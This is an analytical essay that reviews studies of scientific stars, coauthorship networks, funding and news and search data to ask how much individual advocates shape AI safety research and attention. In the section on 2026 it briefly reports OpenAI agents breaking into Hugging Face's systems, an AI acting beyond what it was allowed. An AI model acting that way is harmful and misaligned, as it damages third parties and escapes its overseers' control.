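Control over grants and journals does not explain why outsiders stayed away from the stars' subfields. Azoulay and colleagues found that only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited a journal. Six people are too few to have caused an average effect across thousands of subfields, and excluding them hardly changed the results.

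Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that the star's mere presence deterred outsiders. An outsider might reasonably expect little reward for challenging a topic's leading figure, and so wait or work on something else. Consistent with this, outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median. They rose by only about 4% after the death of a less-cited star, and this smaller rise could be due to chance. The increase was also larger where the star had written a bigger share of the subfield's papers.

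This evidence for deterrence is indirect, because the data do not include people who considered entering a subfield and decided against it. The size of the star's grants mattered even more than citations. Outsiders' papers rose by about 18% after the death of a star with above-median NIH funding and by about 1% after the death of one with less. Azoulay and colleagues treat grants as another sign of eminence, but the death of someone with large grants may also free money for others, even if that person never sat on a panel. Deterrence may well be the main explanation, but this study cannot fully separate it from competition for money.

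After a highly cited star died, outsiders wrote about 14% more papers in the subfield if few or none of the star's collaborators had recently served on NIH panels, but no more than before if many had. Outsiders also entered less where collaborators held much of the subfield's funding, where collaborators had written many editorials (a sign that they edited journals), and where researchers in the subfield mostly wrote papers with one another. These comparisons all point in the same direction, but several of the differences could be due to chance. They are also only correlations, since subfields whose members hold many influential positions may differ in other ways. If the pattern is real, a star's influence can continue after the star's death when the star's colleagues hold positions of power.

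### Prominent authors and the spread of new ideas

These studies of deaths concern people who already led an established topic, but an advocate is more often trying to get others to take up a new idea. *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023) followed 56,540 new ideas through more than 38 million papers in every field. The researchers counted a new word or phrase in a title or abstract as a new idea, so their list includes "dark energy", "social media" and "smartphone". For each year from 1993 to 2016, they asked which features of an idea predicted how many papers would use it the following year.

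Two of Cheng and colleagues' hypotheses concern advocates directly. The first was that ideas spread further when prominent authors use them. They measured prominence by how central an author was in the network of coauthors from the previous ten years. The second was that ideas spread further when they have persistent champions. They measured this by whether the authors who used an idea one year used it at a similar rate the next. The table shows how the number of papers using an idea changes when each feature rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much ideas typically differ from the average.

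| Feature of the idea | Change in papers the following year |
|---|---|
| More prominent authors | +5% |
| More persistent authors | +2% |
| Authors who have more often worked with one another | −15% |
| Links to well-established ideas | +15% |
| A close fit with an existing research topic | +25% |
| Steady use alongside the same other ideas | +53% |

An author's prominence therefore matters, but less than one might expect from Merton's Matthew effect, by which famous scientists get more readers and credit. The estimate compares ideas published in journals of similar standing, so it could miss cases where famous authors help an idea by getting it into a better journal. But even without adjusting for journal standing and other factors, the effect is only about 7%. Prominent scientists may also choose ideas that would have spread anyway, which would make even these small figures too high.

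Cheng and colleagues call the effect of persistent authors "mostly negligible". This is weaker evidence against champions than it sounds, because their measure describes everyone who used an idea, and one devoted person among 500 occasional users would barely affect it. That person could also have been decisive in the idea's first two years and irrelevant later. The geneticist Michael Ashburner, for example, published repeatedly from 1999 to 2009 on gene ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do. An average across tens of thousands of ideas does not show what would have happened to gene ontology without him.

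Ideas spread most widely when they reached people who had not worked with one another. Colleagues who often write together know much the same things and people, so another convert among them brings few new readers. An author from a separate group can adapt the idea to that group's problems and introduce it to people who might not otherwise have come across it. The difference grew as ideas aged. A drop of one standard deviation in the authors' ties to each other was associated with about one extra paper a year in an idea's first seven years, and more than 15 a year after two decades.

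However, part of this pattern may be arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues measured ties as the share of author pairs who had worked together. The 11 people who wrote the first paper on gene ontology had all worked together, so the share was 100%. By 2016, there were 6,154 authors and the share was below 0.1%, even though each had worked with five or six of the others on average. The share almost has to fall as an idea becomes popular, and popular ideas tend to stay popular the following year. The researchers did not adjust for how many papers were already using an idea, so the 15% figure may overstate the benefit of reaching separate groups.

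### Whether the findings apply to AI safety

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields structured differently from biomedicine, where researchers mostly work in many small, fairly independent subfields. In fields that need expensive equipment, the rules about who can use it are likely to favour insiders as successors. Where people work alone or in very small groups, newcomers may face fewer obstacles. Azoulay and colleagues leave open whether any of this holds in industry, where the market influences which approaches people choose.

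AI safety research varies widely in how easily outsiders can enter it. Agent foundations is closer to pure mathematics, and anyone with the ability and time can try it. Work on the largest models depends on computing power and internal access, which a few companies control. If the head of an interpretability team left one of those companies, the company would decide who continued the team's experiments, so an outsider could not simply take them over. In biomedicine, the closest equivalent to such capital-heavy research is large clinical trials. The results were similar in subfields with many of these trials, but those subfields made up only a tenth of the sample, too few for a firm conclusion.

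AI safety is also much younger and smaller. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so plenty of outsiders could take up a topic when its leader died. AI safety has far fewer people, so one of its problems could lose its leading researcher and have no one ready to take it up. Azoulay and colleagues also note that gatekeeping may help a field at its beginning, when shared assumptions and methods allow people to build on each other's work. The stars in their sample were eminent researchers, many of whom were not advocates. Movement theory describes people who have to persuade colleagues that their subject is worth studying, and few of these stars had to do that.

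The effect of losing a researcher also depends on how much of the work comes from that person's collaborators. In the biomedical subfields, collaborators wrote 11% of the papers, and the total rose slightly. If collaborators wrote half the papers in some area of AI safety and the percentages from biomedicine applied there, their 20.7% decline would outweigh the 8.6% rise among others, and the total would fall by about 6%. The total would fall whenever collaborators wrote more than about 29% of the papers. There is no particular reason to expect these exact percentages in AI safety, but work on a problem with only a handful of researchers, most of whom have worked together, is more likely to shrink than work in the typical biomedical subfield. These figures also exclude the papers that the lost researcher would have written, which could be a large part of the total if only two people work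 on the problem.

Advocates in AI safety also usually change employers rather than leave the field, as several people who left OpenAI did. They may keep working with some of their old collaborators, which should make the decline among collaborators smaller. They remain prominent, so people who hesitated to challenge them before have the same reason to hesitate now. An advocate who gives up the subject entirely is more comparable to a scientist who dies, but the decision to quit, unlike a sudden death, is usually related to how the work is going.

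## Publication counts and collaboration networks in AI safety

The estimates from biomedicine rest on thousands of small subfields observed over decades. AI safety is too young for comparable records, but several groups have counted its papers and mapped who writes with whom. These data can show whether collaboration centers on a few people and whether work on one problem grew faster than work on others. They don't show why researchers chose their topics, so they are weaker evidence of what an advocate caused.

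### Sorting authors into safety and ethics

In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller published a network study of how much AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased or intrusive systems. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them using 114 keywords for safety, such as "loss of control", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". The keywords matched 11,831 papers. Because the keywords had also matched many unrelated papers in a trial, they then used a language model to screen each title and abstract and keep only papers mainly about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

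Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. They called a paper pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored in between. They scored authors the same way across all their papers, so a single ethics keyword across ten papers was enough to make a safety researcher a mixed author. They then dropped everyone with only one paper. Of the 4,564 authors who remained, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed.

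Two authors have a tie in this network if they have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of ties joined people in the same group, and conclude that the two communities rarely collaborate. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties were to other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were to other ethics researchers. All three percentages are consistent with a network that has about 77 ties within ethics and 36 between the two groups for every 100 within safety, and no other ties. This suggests that they either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one group. If they left out the mixed authors, the 83.1% describes only specialists and excludes half the network, including the people most likely to connect the two groups.

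Another of their measures gives a less stark picture. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were linked by a chain of five ties or fewer, compared with 21.5% with randomly assigned labels. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were linked this closely, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

### What a broker does

An advocate could matter without doing much research by acting as a broker, a person who connects otherwise separate groups. Cheng and colleagues found that ideas spread furthest when they reached people who had not worked with one another.

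In a hypothetical network, three safety authors and three ethics authors have all written with the same broker. One safety author has also written with one ethics author, and there are no other ties. Of the nine possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, one is connected directly, and the shortest path between the members of each of the other eight runs through the broker. If the broker leaves, those eight pairs are no longer connected.

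Now suppose that the three safety authors have also written with one another, and so have the three ethics authors. The broker still lies on a shortest path for eight of the nine pairs, although four of those pairs now have an equally short route through the direct coauthors. But if the broker leaves this time, all nine pairs stay connected, some by a longer route. So the share of shortest paths that run through someone doesn't show how many pairs would be disconnected if that person left.

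Roytburg and Miller found that the 1% of authors with the most coauthors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors in the real network. They compared this with two kinds of random network. In one, they kept every tie but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors, and the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics, because a few dozen very well-connected authors would link almost any two groups drawn from these papers.

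In the other random network, each author kept the same number of coauthors, but the coauthors were chosen at random. The top 1% then lay on only 38.3% of paths. So the concentration depends on both how many coauthors authors have and who those coauthors are.

### Removing the best-connected authors

Roytburg and Miller next deleted the authors with the most coauthors and measured the paths again. Their figures do not support their claim of extreme fragility, with connections collapsing far faster than in the random networks. The table gives the share of shortest paths between the groups that ran through the top 5% of authors.

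| Authors removed | Actual network | Random labels | Random coauthors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Removing 100 authors lowered the share by 6.3 percentage points in the actual network, 8.9 points with random labels and 32.8 points with random coauthors.

Roytburg and Miller instead emphasise that the share of paths running through the top 1% was zero once they had removed 100 authors. But it was also zero in both random networks, probably because the measure follows the original top 1%, about 46 people, and deleting the 100 best-connected authors deletes all of them. This explanation is not certain, because the top 1% still had 13.2% of paths after the removal of 50 authors, which should also have deleted the whole group.

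These shares describe which routes the remaining paths take, so even a steep fall in them would not show that the two communities had lost touch. Fragility depends on how many pairs lose every route to each other, as eight did in the first invented network, but the table does not give that number. The best available substitute is the share of ties within groups. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised it from 83.1% to 85.8%, so ties between the groups fell from 16.9% to 14.2% of the total, a modest change given how well connected those authors were. Removing 400 authors, nearly 9% of the network, raised the share within groups to 90.7%.

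In the abstract of the first version, Roytburg and Miller wrote that removing even a small number of authors or papers "dramatically increases network segregation". They dropped that sentence from the abstract when they published the paper in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, but kept the claim about the network's fragility, with the same figures, in the body.

Simulating the network without one person also assumes that nobody would have taken that person's place. In biomedicine, outsiders moved into a topic after its leading scientist died. If someone else would have introduced the same people to each other a year later, the simulation exaggerates the loss.

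### What coauthorship leaves out

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of peer review, partly to avoid counting the same paper twice. This is reasonable in many fields, but much AI safety work never goes to a conference. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. They built their collection of 1,780 safety papers by extending an earlier literature review with papers from the websites of 35 organisations and of individual researchers. They still excluded blog posts, where people in the field often discuss the newest work. Companies may not publish their findings at all. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes corporate research as increasingly kept internal.

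Coauthorship is also different from influence. The network shows who is well placed to spread an idea, but not who has tried to. An essayist whose arguments bring hundreds of people into the field may have almost no coauthors, and would barely appear in it. A professor with 40 doctoral students would look like a hub even without ever having urged anyone outside the laboratory to work on safety.

Some of these objections apply less to *What holds AI safety together*, in which social science doctoral students mapped 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors. They included influential work whether or not a conference had published it. They found that fewer than 10% of authors had changed or combined affiliations across these papers, for instance by moving from a university to a company, but that this group made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often a person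 lies on the shortest paths between others in the network. The students concluded that a small group of people who move between institutions holds the field together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers in the sample but were less central than the leading universities.

Part of the result about affiliations follows from how betweenness works. Someone who wrote only one paper is linked only to its coauthors, who are all linked to one another, so that person never lies on a shortest path between two others and has a betweenness of zero. Only people with at least two papers can score above zero, and they also have more chances to list a second affiliation. A fairer comparison would be between authors with the same number of papers.

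The students chose papers by starting from landmark papers and searching for the work of prominent researchers, which makes those researchers more likely to turn out to be central. One commenter pointed out that the training programme MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole sample. Others suggested using a much larger and less selective collection, and the students agreed that this would be an important check.

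### How concentrated citations are

Citations are very concentrated in science generally. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) reports that at leading universities such as Princeton and Cambridge, about 10% of scientists account for about 65% of citations, and the less-cited half account for only 3%. Citations in AI safety would have to be more concentrated than that to suggest that the field is unusually dependent on a few people.

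The available citation figures for AI safety are averages, which do not show whether a few papers receive most of the citations. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* also put safety at about 2% of AI research, after growing 312% between 2018 and 2023. An average of 28 could mean that most safety papers are fairly well cited, but it could equally come from a hundred papers of which two have 1,400 citations each and the rest have none.

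Evidence on whether well-connected authors attract citations is better for machine learning as a whole. In *Beyond Content*, Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 17,942 papers from the three leading machine learning conferences. They calculated how central each paper's authors were in the network of past collaborations, and how the paper's citations ranked among papers from the same year. Papers by more central authors ranked higher, even after the researchers used a language model to adjust for the content of titles and abstracts.

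The connections of the whole team predicted citations better than those of the first or last author alone. This is some evidence against the idea that one famous name attracts readers to a paper, although Jie and colleagues also found that papers did better if they had a coauthor much more central than the first author. Adding the authors' network positions to a model that already used the paper's content reduced its prediction error by only 2.4% to 4.8%. Some of that reduction may reflect research quality, since well-connected researchers may do better experiments, and a title and abstract reveal little about how good an experiment was.

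### Whether interpretability outgrew its field

Collaboration networks do not show how much work a particular problem receives. The broadest source for that is a dataset posted in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a grant or an important paper, and sorts them into 18 research directions. A separate part counts papers on the preprint server arXiv that match keywords for each of 23 directions.

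The compiler warns that the number of events reflects how much the dataset recorded, not how much happened. The dataset contains 33 non-grant events for 2022 and 2023 and 82 for the following two and a half years, but the compiler searched recent sources several extra times, so the field may have grown much less than these counts suggest. Event counts can also make an active topic look inactive. The last event listed for reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people would approve of, dates from 2017. But the number of papers on it and related methods of training models on human preferences rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because companies had made these methods a standard part of building language models.

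By 2020, Chris Olah and others had begun to build interpretability into a distinct research area. The paper counts allow a rough test of whether it grew faster than the rest of AI safety. The dataset's total for the field counts each paper once, even if it matches several keywords.

| Year | Interpretability papers | All AI safety papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
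| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

Between 2021 and 2025, the number of interpretability papers grew by a factor of about 9.5, while the number in the whole field grew by a factor of nearly 11. The ratio of interpretability papers to the field's total therefore fell from about 20% to about 17%. At the 2021 ratio, there would have been about 750 interpretability papers in 2025. Interpretability grew much more slowly than the field until 2024, then grew by a factor of 2.6 in a single year while the field grew by a factor of 1.7. The 9.5-fold increase on its own could make the subject's advocates look very successful, and someone who looked only at the last year might credit its growth to whichever advocate was most visible at the time.

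These ratios are not true shares, because the interpretability search may count papers that the safety search misses. The interpretability search used technical terms such as "sparse autoencoders", a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and a paper can use that term without any of the phrases in the safety search. The ratio could therefore rise because more researchers used interpretability methods for purposes other than safety. The interpretability count also depends heavily on the search terms. An earlier version of the search included the word "interpretability" by itself, and removing it cut the count several-fold.

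*How much of ML research is about AI safety* avoids the nesting problem by assigning each safety paper to a single topic. It used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and the model identified 2,328 as being about safety. Interpretability accounted for 657 of these, or 28%. It became the largest topic in 2023, when it overtook work on making models robust to deliberately misleading inputs. Interpretability therefore grew relative to other safety topics at these conferences while it shrank relative to them in the arXiv counts.

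The conference figures are also far lower than the others, with 744 safety papers in 2025 compared with 3,813 on arXiv. A third method, described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, started with about 350 papers, collected papers that cited at least three of them, and ended with nearly 4,000. This method favours work that cites the starting papers, so a researcher who doesn't cite the field's best-known names is less likely to appear.

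Of the 2,328 conference papers, only two were about AI welfare and nine about AI control, which is research on using models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Both topics have active advocates and organisations behind them. Those advocates may have had little influence on academic researchers, or the people who work on these topics may publish elsewhere.

### Whether papers follow money

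If large funders determine which problems researchers work on, a prominent advocate might matter mainly by persuading a funder. The LessWrong dataset offers a way to check whether they do, because it includes $763.6 million in individual grants and government programmes. For each problem, the dataset's compiler calculated how many papers the grants would have produced at the field's average rate per dollar, and compared that with the actual number.

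Interpretability had received only $1.04 million in grants that named it as their purpose, but it had about 37 times as many papers as this method predicted. Research on training models from human preferences had no such grants but produced 1,777 papers in a year. Agent foundations, scalable oversight and AI governance had fewer papers than the method predicted from their grants. At first sight, researchers did not simply follow the grants.

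But grant totals omit the salaries that companies pay, which for interpretability could exceed everything the dataset records. If one laboratory employed 20 interpretability researchers at $500,000 each, it would spend $10 million a year, nearly ten times the interpretability grants recorded across all years. The dataset also excludes computing power without a published price, such as the fifth of its computing capacity that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team before dissolving the team. It separates investments from grants, so the grant totals omit the $50 million that Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised from investors. Counting that sum would increase the recorded money for interpretability almost 50-fold, roughly enough to explain the gap.

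Grants for other purposes may also support interpretability. The largest category in the dataset, at $326.1 million, is building up the field, which includes programmes that train new researchers. Some of those researchers go on to study interpretability, but none of the money counts as interpretability funding. The large figures for some other problems are also uncertain, because they include budgets that governments had announced but not necessarily spent.

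The order of events could be more informative than the totals. Research on AI control received grants from 2021, before the number of papers rose, as one would expect if funding led to the research. Evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities, had no recorded grants before 2024 and then received about $96.7 million, nearly all of it within two years and mostly from governments. Governments may have funded evaluations because researchers and companies were already developing them. If so, an advocate who persuaded researchers first could have influenced funders later.

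Acknowledgements in published papers measure funders' reach more directly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), while the next philanthropic funder was credited in ten. Those 120 are only about one in twenty safety papers, but the share Coefficient Giving supported is probably higher, because the search could miss acknowledgements and researchers whose employer has a grant may not mention the donor.

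The same analysis checked safety papers for any link to a list of known safety organisations and funders, including the large companies. It found one for 5 of the 9 papers in 2019 and for 150 of 954 in 2026. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting percentage, but most of the later growth clearly came from researchers with no recorded link to these organisations. Advocates may still have influenced these researchers through writing or talks, which would leave no trace in an acknowledgement. Or the researchers may have started to work on safety because language models had become the main subject of machine learning, in which case many would probably have done so without the advocates.

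## News coverage and search data around public warnings

Research papers take months or years to appear, so counting them shows only roughly how any one speech or resignation affected attention. News articles and internet searches have exact dates. If a famous scientist gives a warning on Monday and coverage of the subject has doubled by Wednesday, the warning is an obvious possible cause. But warnings about AI have mostly come in clusters, usually when AI was already in the news for other reasons, which makes the effect of any one warning hard to isolate.

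### What a before-and-after series can show

Suppose that for several months a group of newspapers has published 20 articles a week about extinction from AI. A well-known scientist then warns of the danger, and over the next four weeks the newspapers publish 60, 50, 40 and 30 articles before going back to 20. If they would otherwise have kept to 20 a week, which is a reasonable assumption after months at that rate, the warning produced 100 extra articles.

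It would be unreasonable if coverage had already been growing by 10 articles a week. On that trend, the newspapers would have published 30, 40, 50 and 60 articles in those four weeks. That is 180 in total, the same number they did publish, so the warning would have brought coverage forward without adding to it.

Now suppose coverage had been steady, but an open letter on the same subject appeared in the third week and newspapers published 90 articles that week. If coverage would otherwise have fallen to 40 articles, the letter added 50. If it would have stayed at the second week's 50, the letter added 40. Nobody can observe which is right, because the letter appeared while the scientist's warning was still affecting coverage. The warning may also have helped the organisers find signatories, and so contributed to the letter's coverage. The estimate for each event depends more on a guess about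 the other when the two are closer together.

A comparison series helps, as it did in the studies of biomedical subfields. If articles about AI and jobs tripled in the same weeks as articles about AI and extinction, a popular new product would explain both increases better than a warning about extinction would.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three of the best-known warnings about AI followed within six months, along with other events that would have drawn coverage by themselves.

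| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems |
| 1 May | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google and is warning about AI |
| 16 May | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies to the US Senate |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction |

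Hinton's research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, so reporters could hardly dismiss him as an outsider. But he left Google only 40 days after the pause letter and 29 days before the extinction statement. He also signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so some coverage of the statement was also about him. He was not the first to bring experts' fears to a wide readership, either. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites *New York Times* pieces from March by Ezra Klein and Yuval Noah Harari, both of whom wrote that many AI experts saw a possible threat to humanity's future.

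The most detailed count of news from those months, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), compares the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The abstract gives a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly averages in the body are 132 articles before the release and 842 after, a little over sixfold. Even that may be slightly too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which seems to favour recent pages.

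Ryazanov and colleagues then used software to label the kinds of situation described in each sentence about AI. Labels for somebody making a statement rose from 2.5% to 3.5% of all labels, and labels for people in charge of companies or governments rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. Labels for warnings tripled from under 0.1%. The researchers interpret these increases as a turn towards experts and political leaders. That is plausible for leaders, but the evidence about experts is weaker because the researchers did not record who was speaking, and some of the new "speakers" were chatbots that reporters had quoted.

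Coverage of danger grew mainly because coverage of AI grew. The share of articles that mentioned some kind of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Based on the monthly averages, there were about 300 such articles in the first six months and 2,260 in the second. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would have been about 1,900 in the second. So the overall growth in AI reporting, whether caused by ChatGPT or something else, accounts for roughly four-fifths of the increase. Much of the remainder concerned fraud, cheating and other present uses, although vague references to threats from AI also became more common.

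These figures cannot isolate Hinton's effect. The study compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, and Hinton left Google five months into the second period. Most of the "after" data comes from December to April, before he left. The researchers offer to share their articles, so someone could compare the warnings published in April with those published in May. But May also included Altman's testimony and then the extinction statement, and April's figures would include the aftermath of the pause letter.

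Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, rose from 15 to 100, but their share of all AI articles stayed at about 1.9%. This was the subject closest to Hinton's concerns, so the steady share is some evidence that the advocates had not changed what reporters wrote about. The data end on 31 May, one day after the extinction statement, so they would not show a later shift.

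Coverage over a longer period suggests that any such shift was limited. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract the harms mentioned in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks appeared most often, followed by legal risks. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risk. The study retrieved the text of only about a quarter of the articles it sought, partly because of paywalls, and newspapers that charge readers may cover the subject differently. Still, existential risk remained a small part of the coverage of AI harms, even though 17 months of the period came after the extinction statement.

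### Who wrote the opinion pieces in Sweden

News reports don't show whether an advocate sought attention or a reporter sought a quotation. Opinion articles are more direct evidence, because their writers choose the subject. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI and judged 74 of them to be actually about AI. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, and politicians wrote 14.

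Only 11 articles made long-term risks, such as extinction, part of their main argument. One mathematician wrote four of them. Politicians wrote none, and neither did computer scientists, who wrote more articles overall than scholars in any other discipline. If the mathematician had written nothing and no one else had written similar articles instead, Swedish readers would have seen seven such articles rather than 11. This is direct evidence of one person's contribution to the supply of arguments, but not of its effect. The study did not track what readers, reporters or politicians did afterwards, so although Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite is "steering the debate", they have shown only that academics wrote the most articles.

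The dates also weaken the idea that famous foreigners started the Swedish discussion of extinction. On 18 February 2023, a month before the pause letter and ten weeks before Hinton left Google, one of the articles about long-term risks accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. The number of articles did rise sharply from January 2023, but the increase was largest for those about short-term risks, such as bias and lost jobs, which none of the three international warnings had put first.

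### What people searched for

Searches are a better guide than news coverage to what the public wanted to know. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but remained extremely low overall. The British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them.

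The peak came at the end of May rather than the beginning, which is some evidence that the extinction statement caused it and not Hinton's departure. But the choice of search term favours the statement. Its single sentence contained the word "extinction", while the *Guardian* headline about Hinton mentioned the dangers of misinformation. Someone who heard about him on the radio would probably have searched for his name, or for "godfather of AI", journalists' nickname for him. Adding up searches for all these terms would be a fairer test.

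Google's figures also need some care because Google Trends does not publish the number of searches, but scales everything on a chart so that the highest point is 100. If searches for one term peaked at a million and those for another at 4,000, the second line would lie flat along the bottom, even if 4,000 was twenty times its usual level. This matters for Trippenbach and colleagues' most striking comparison, which added the terms "AI suicide" and "AI regulation". News about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family blamed a chatbot, sent searches for "AI suicide" far above any level "AI extinction" had reached. Searches for "AI regulation" had been near zero through the pause letter, Hinton's departure, the extinction statement and Bletchley, but rose when the news about Raine spread in August 2025.

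That rise happened without a prominent advocate. Searches about regulation rose more after a death and a lawsuit than after two open letters signed by many of the field's most famous people. The comparison is imperfect, because people who learn of a specific harm have an obvious reason to ask what the law allows, while those who hear a general warning may search for something else. Trippenbach and colleagues were also arguing for a position, that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, and they tested messages to support it. They acknowledge that search figures are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting involvement.

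The British government organised the Bletchley summit despite low public interest, when hardly anyone was searching for AI regulation. Ministers may have been responding to the warnings, to ChatGPT or to their own advisers, but search data can't show which. Nor would it show whether an advocate had influenced a prime minister in a private meeting.

### The wave of 2014 and 2015

Famous people were warning about AI before ordinary people could use much of it. Stephen Hawking and three colleagues published an article on its dangers in the spring of 2014, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Elon Musk recommended the book in August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities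 in January 2015, and Musk gave the institute $10 million the same month.

Ryazanov and colleagues review several studies that place the start of a steep rise in news coverage of AI between 2014 and 2016. The timing fits the idea that celebrities put AI on the agenda, but image and speech recognition were also improving rapidly, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016.

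The tone of the coverage suggests that technology and business contributed more to the increase than the warnings did. Most of the studies in that review found reporting on AI favourable overall, and one found that it had become more optimistic since 2010. If the warnings had caused most of the increase, reporting should have become more fearful. The growth also continued long after the wave of warnings. In one study of mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018, about 40% came from the final year. Hawking and Musk may still have multiplied the small number of articles about losing control of AI, but totals for all AI coverage would not show this, and the review has no monthly count of those articles.

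Another study in the same review found that the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the media space given to AI scholars in Britain and the United States. Reporters evidently return to the same few people. That makes a prominent scientist's warning more likely to reach readers, but if one of the ten had stayed silent, reporters could have turned to the other nine, whom they already knew.

The earlier advocates were famous for other work. Hawking was a physicist and Musk ran car and rocket companies, so critics could fairly reply that neither was an AI researcher. By 2023 the warnings came from people who had built the technology, and readers had tried ChatGPT. Both changes should have made the message more persuasive, but because they happened together, comparing the two waves can't show how much each contributed. The clearest consequence of the first wave is Musk's donation, which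 paid for research whether or not press coverage continued.

### The order of events in 2026

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared at the end of the month. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that more than 1,000 staff from all the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development.

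Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Within minutes, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on safety, replied that Coxon was right. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Hinton also briefed Congress during these months. There seems to be no published count of the news coverage or searches that followed, and no way to separate his effect from other people's.

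| Date in 2026 | Event | Published counts of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None known |
| Late July | More than 1,000 employees sign a letter | None known |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns and Hubinger supports him | Over 100 million views of Coxon's posts in three days; record visits to a Wikipedia article |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | None separate from the resignation |

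The number of views is the weakest of these measures. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person who scrolls past it five times can count as five views, and many viewers will have read only the first line. Visiting an encyclopedia article takes more effort. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* reports that visits to Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold in the week of the resignation and set a record.

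The report gives no starting figure, so a tenfold rise could be large or small in absolute terms. The record is more informative because it implies that fewer people visited the article at any earlier peak, including those after the extinction statement of 2023, the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter. Visits may well have risen on those occasions too, and Wikipedia's public daily figures would show by how much.

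Donations and book sales also rose. Nate Soares's publisher told him that his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superhuman AI had sold more copies on the day after the resignation than it usually sold in a week. Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit funded mainly by grants, received several donations from individuals, including one of $40,000. These are anecdotes from people with an interest in the cause, but they are consistent with the Wikipedia figures.

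### What the polls can and cannot show

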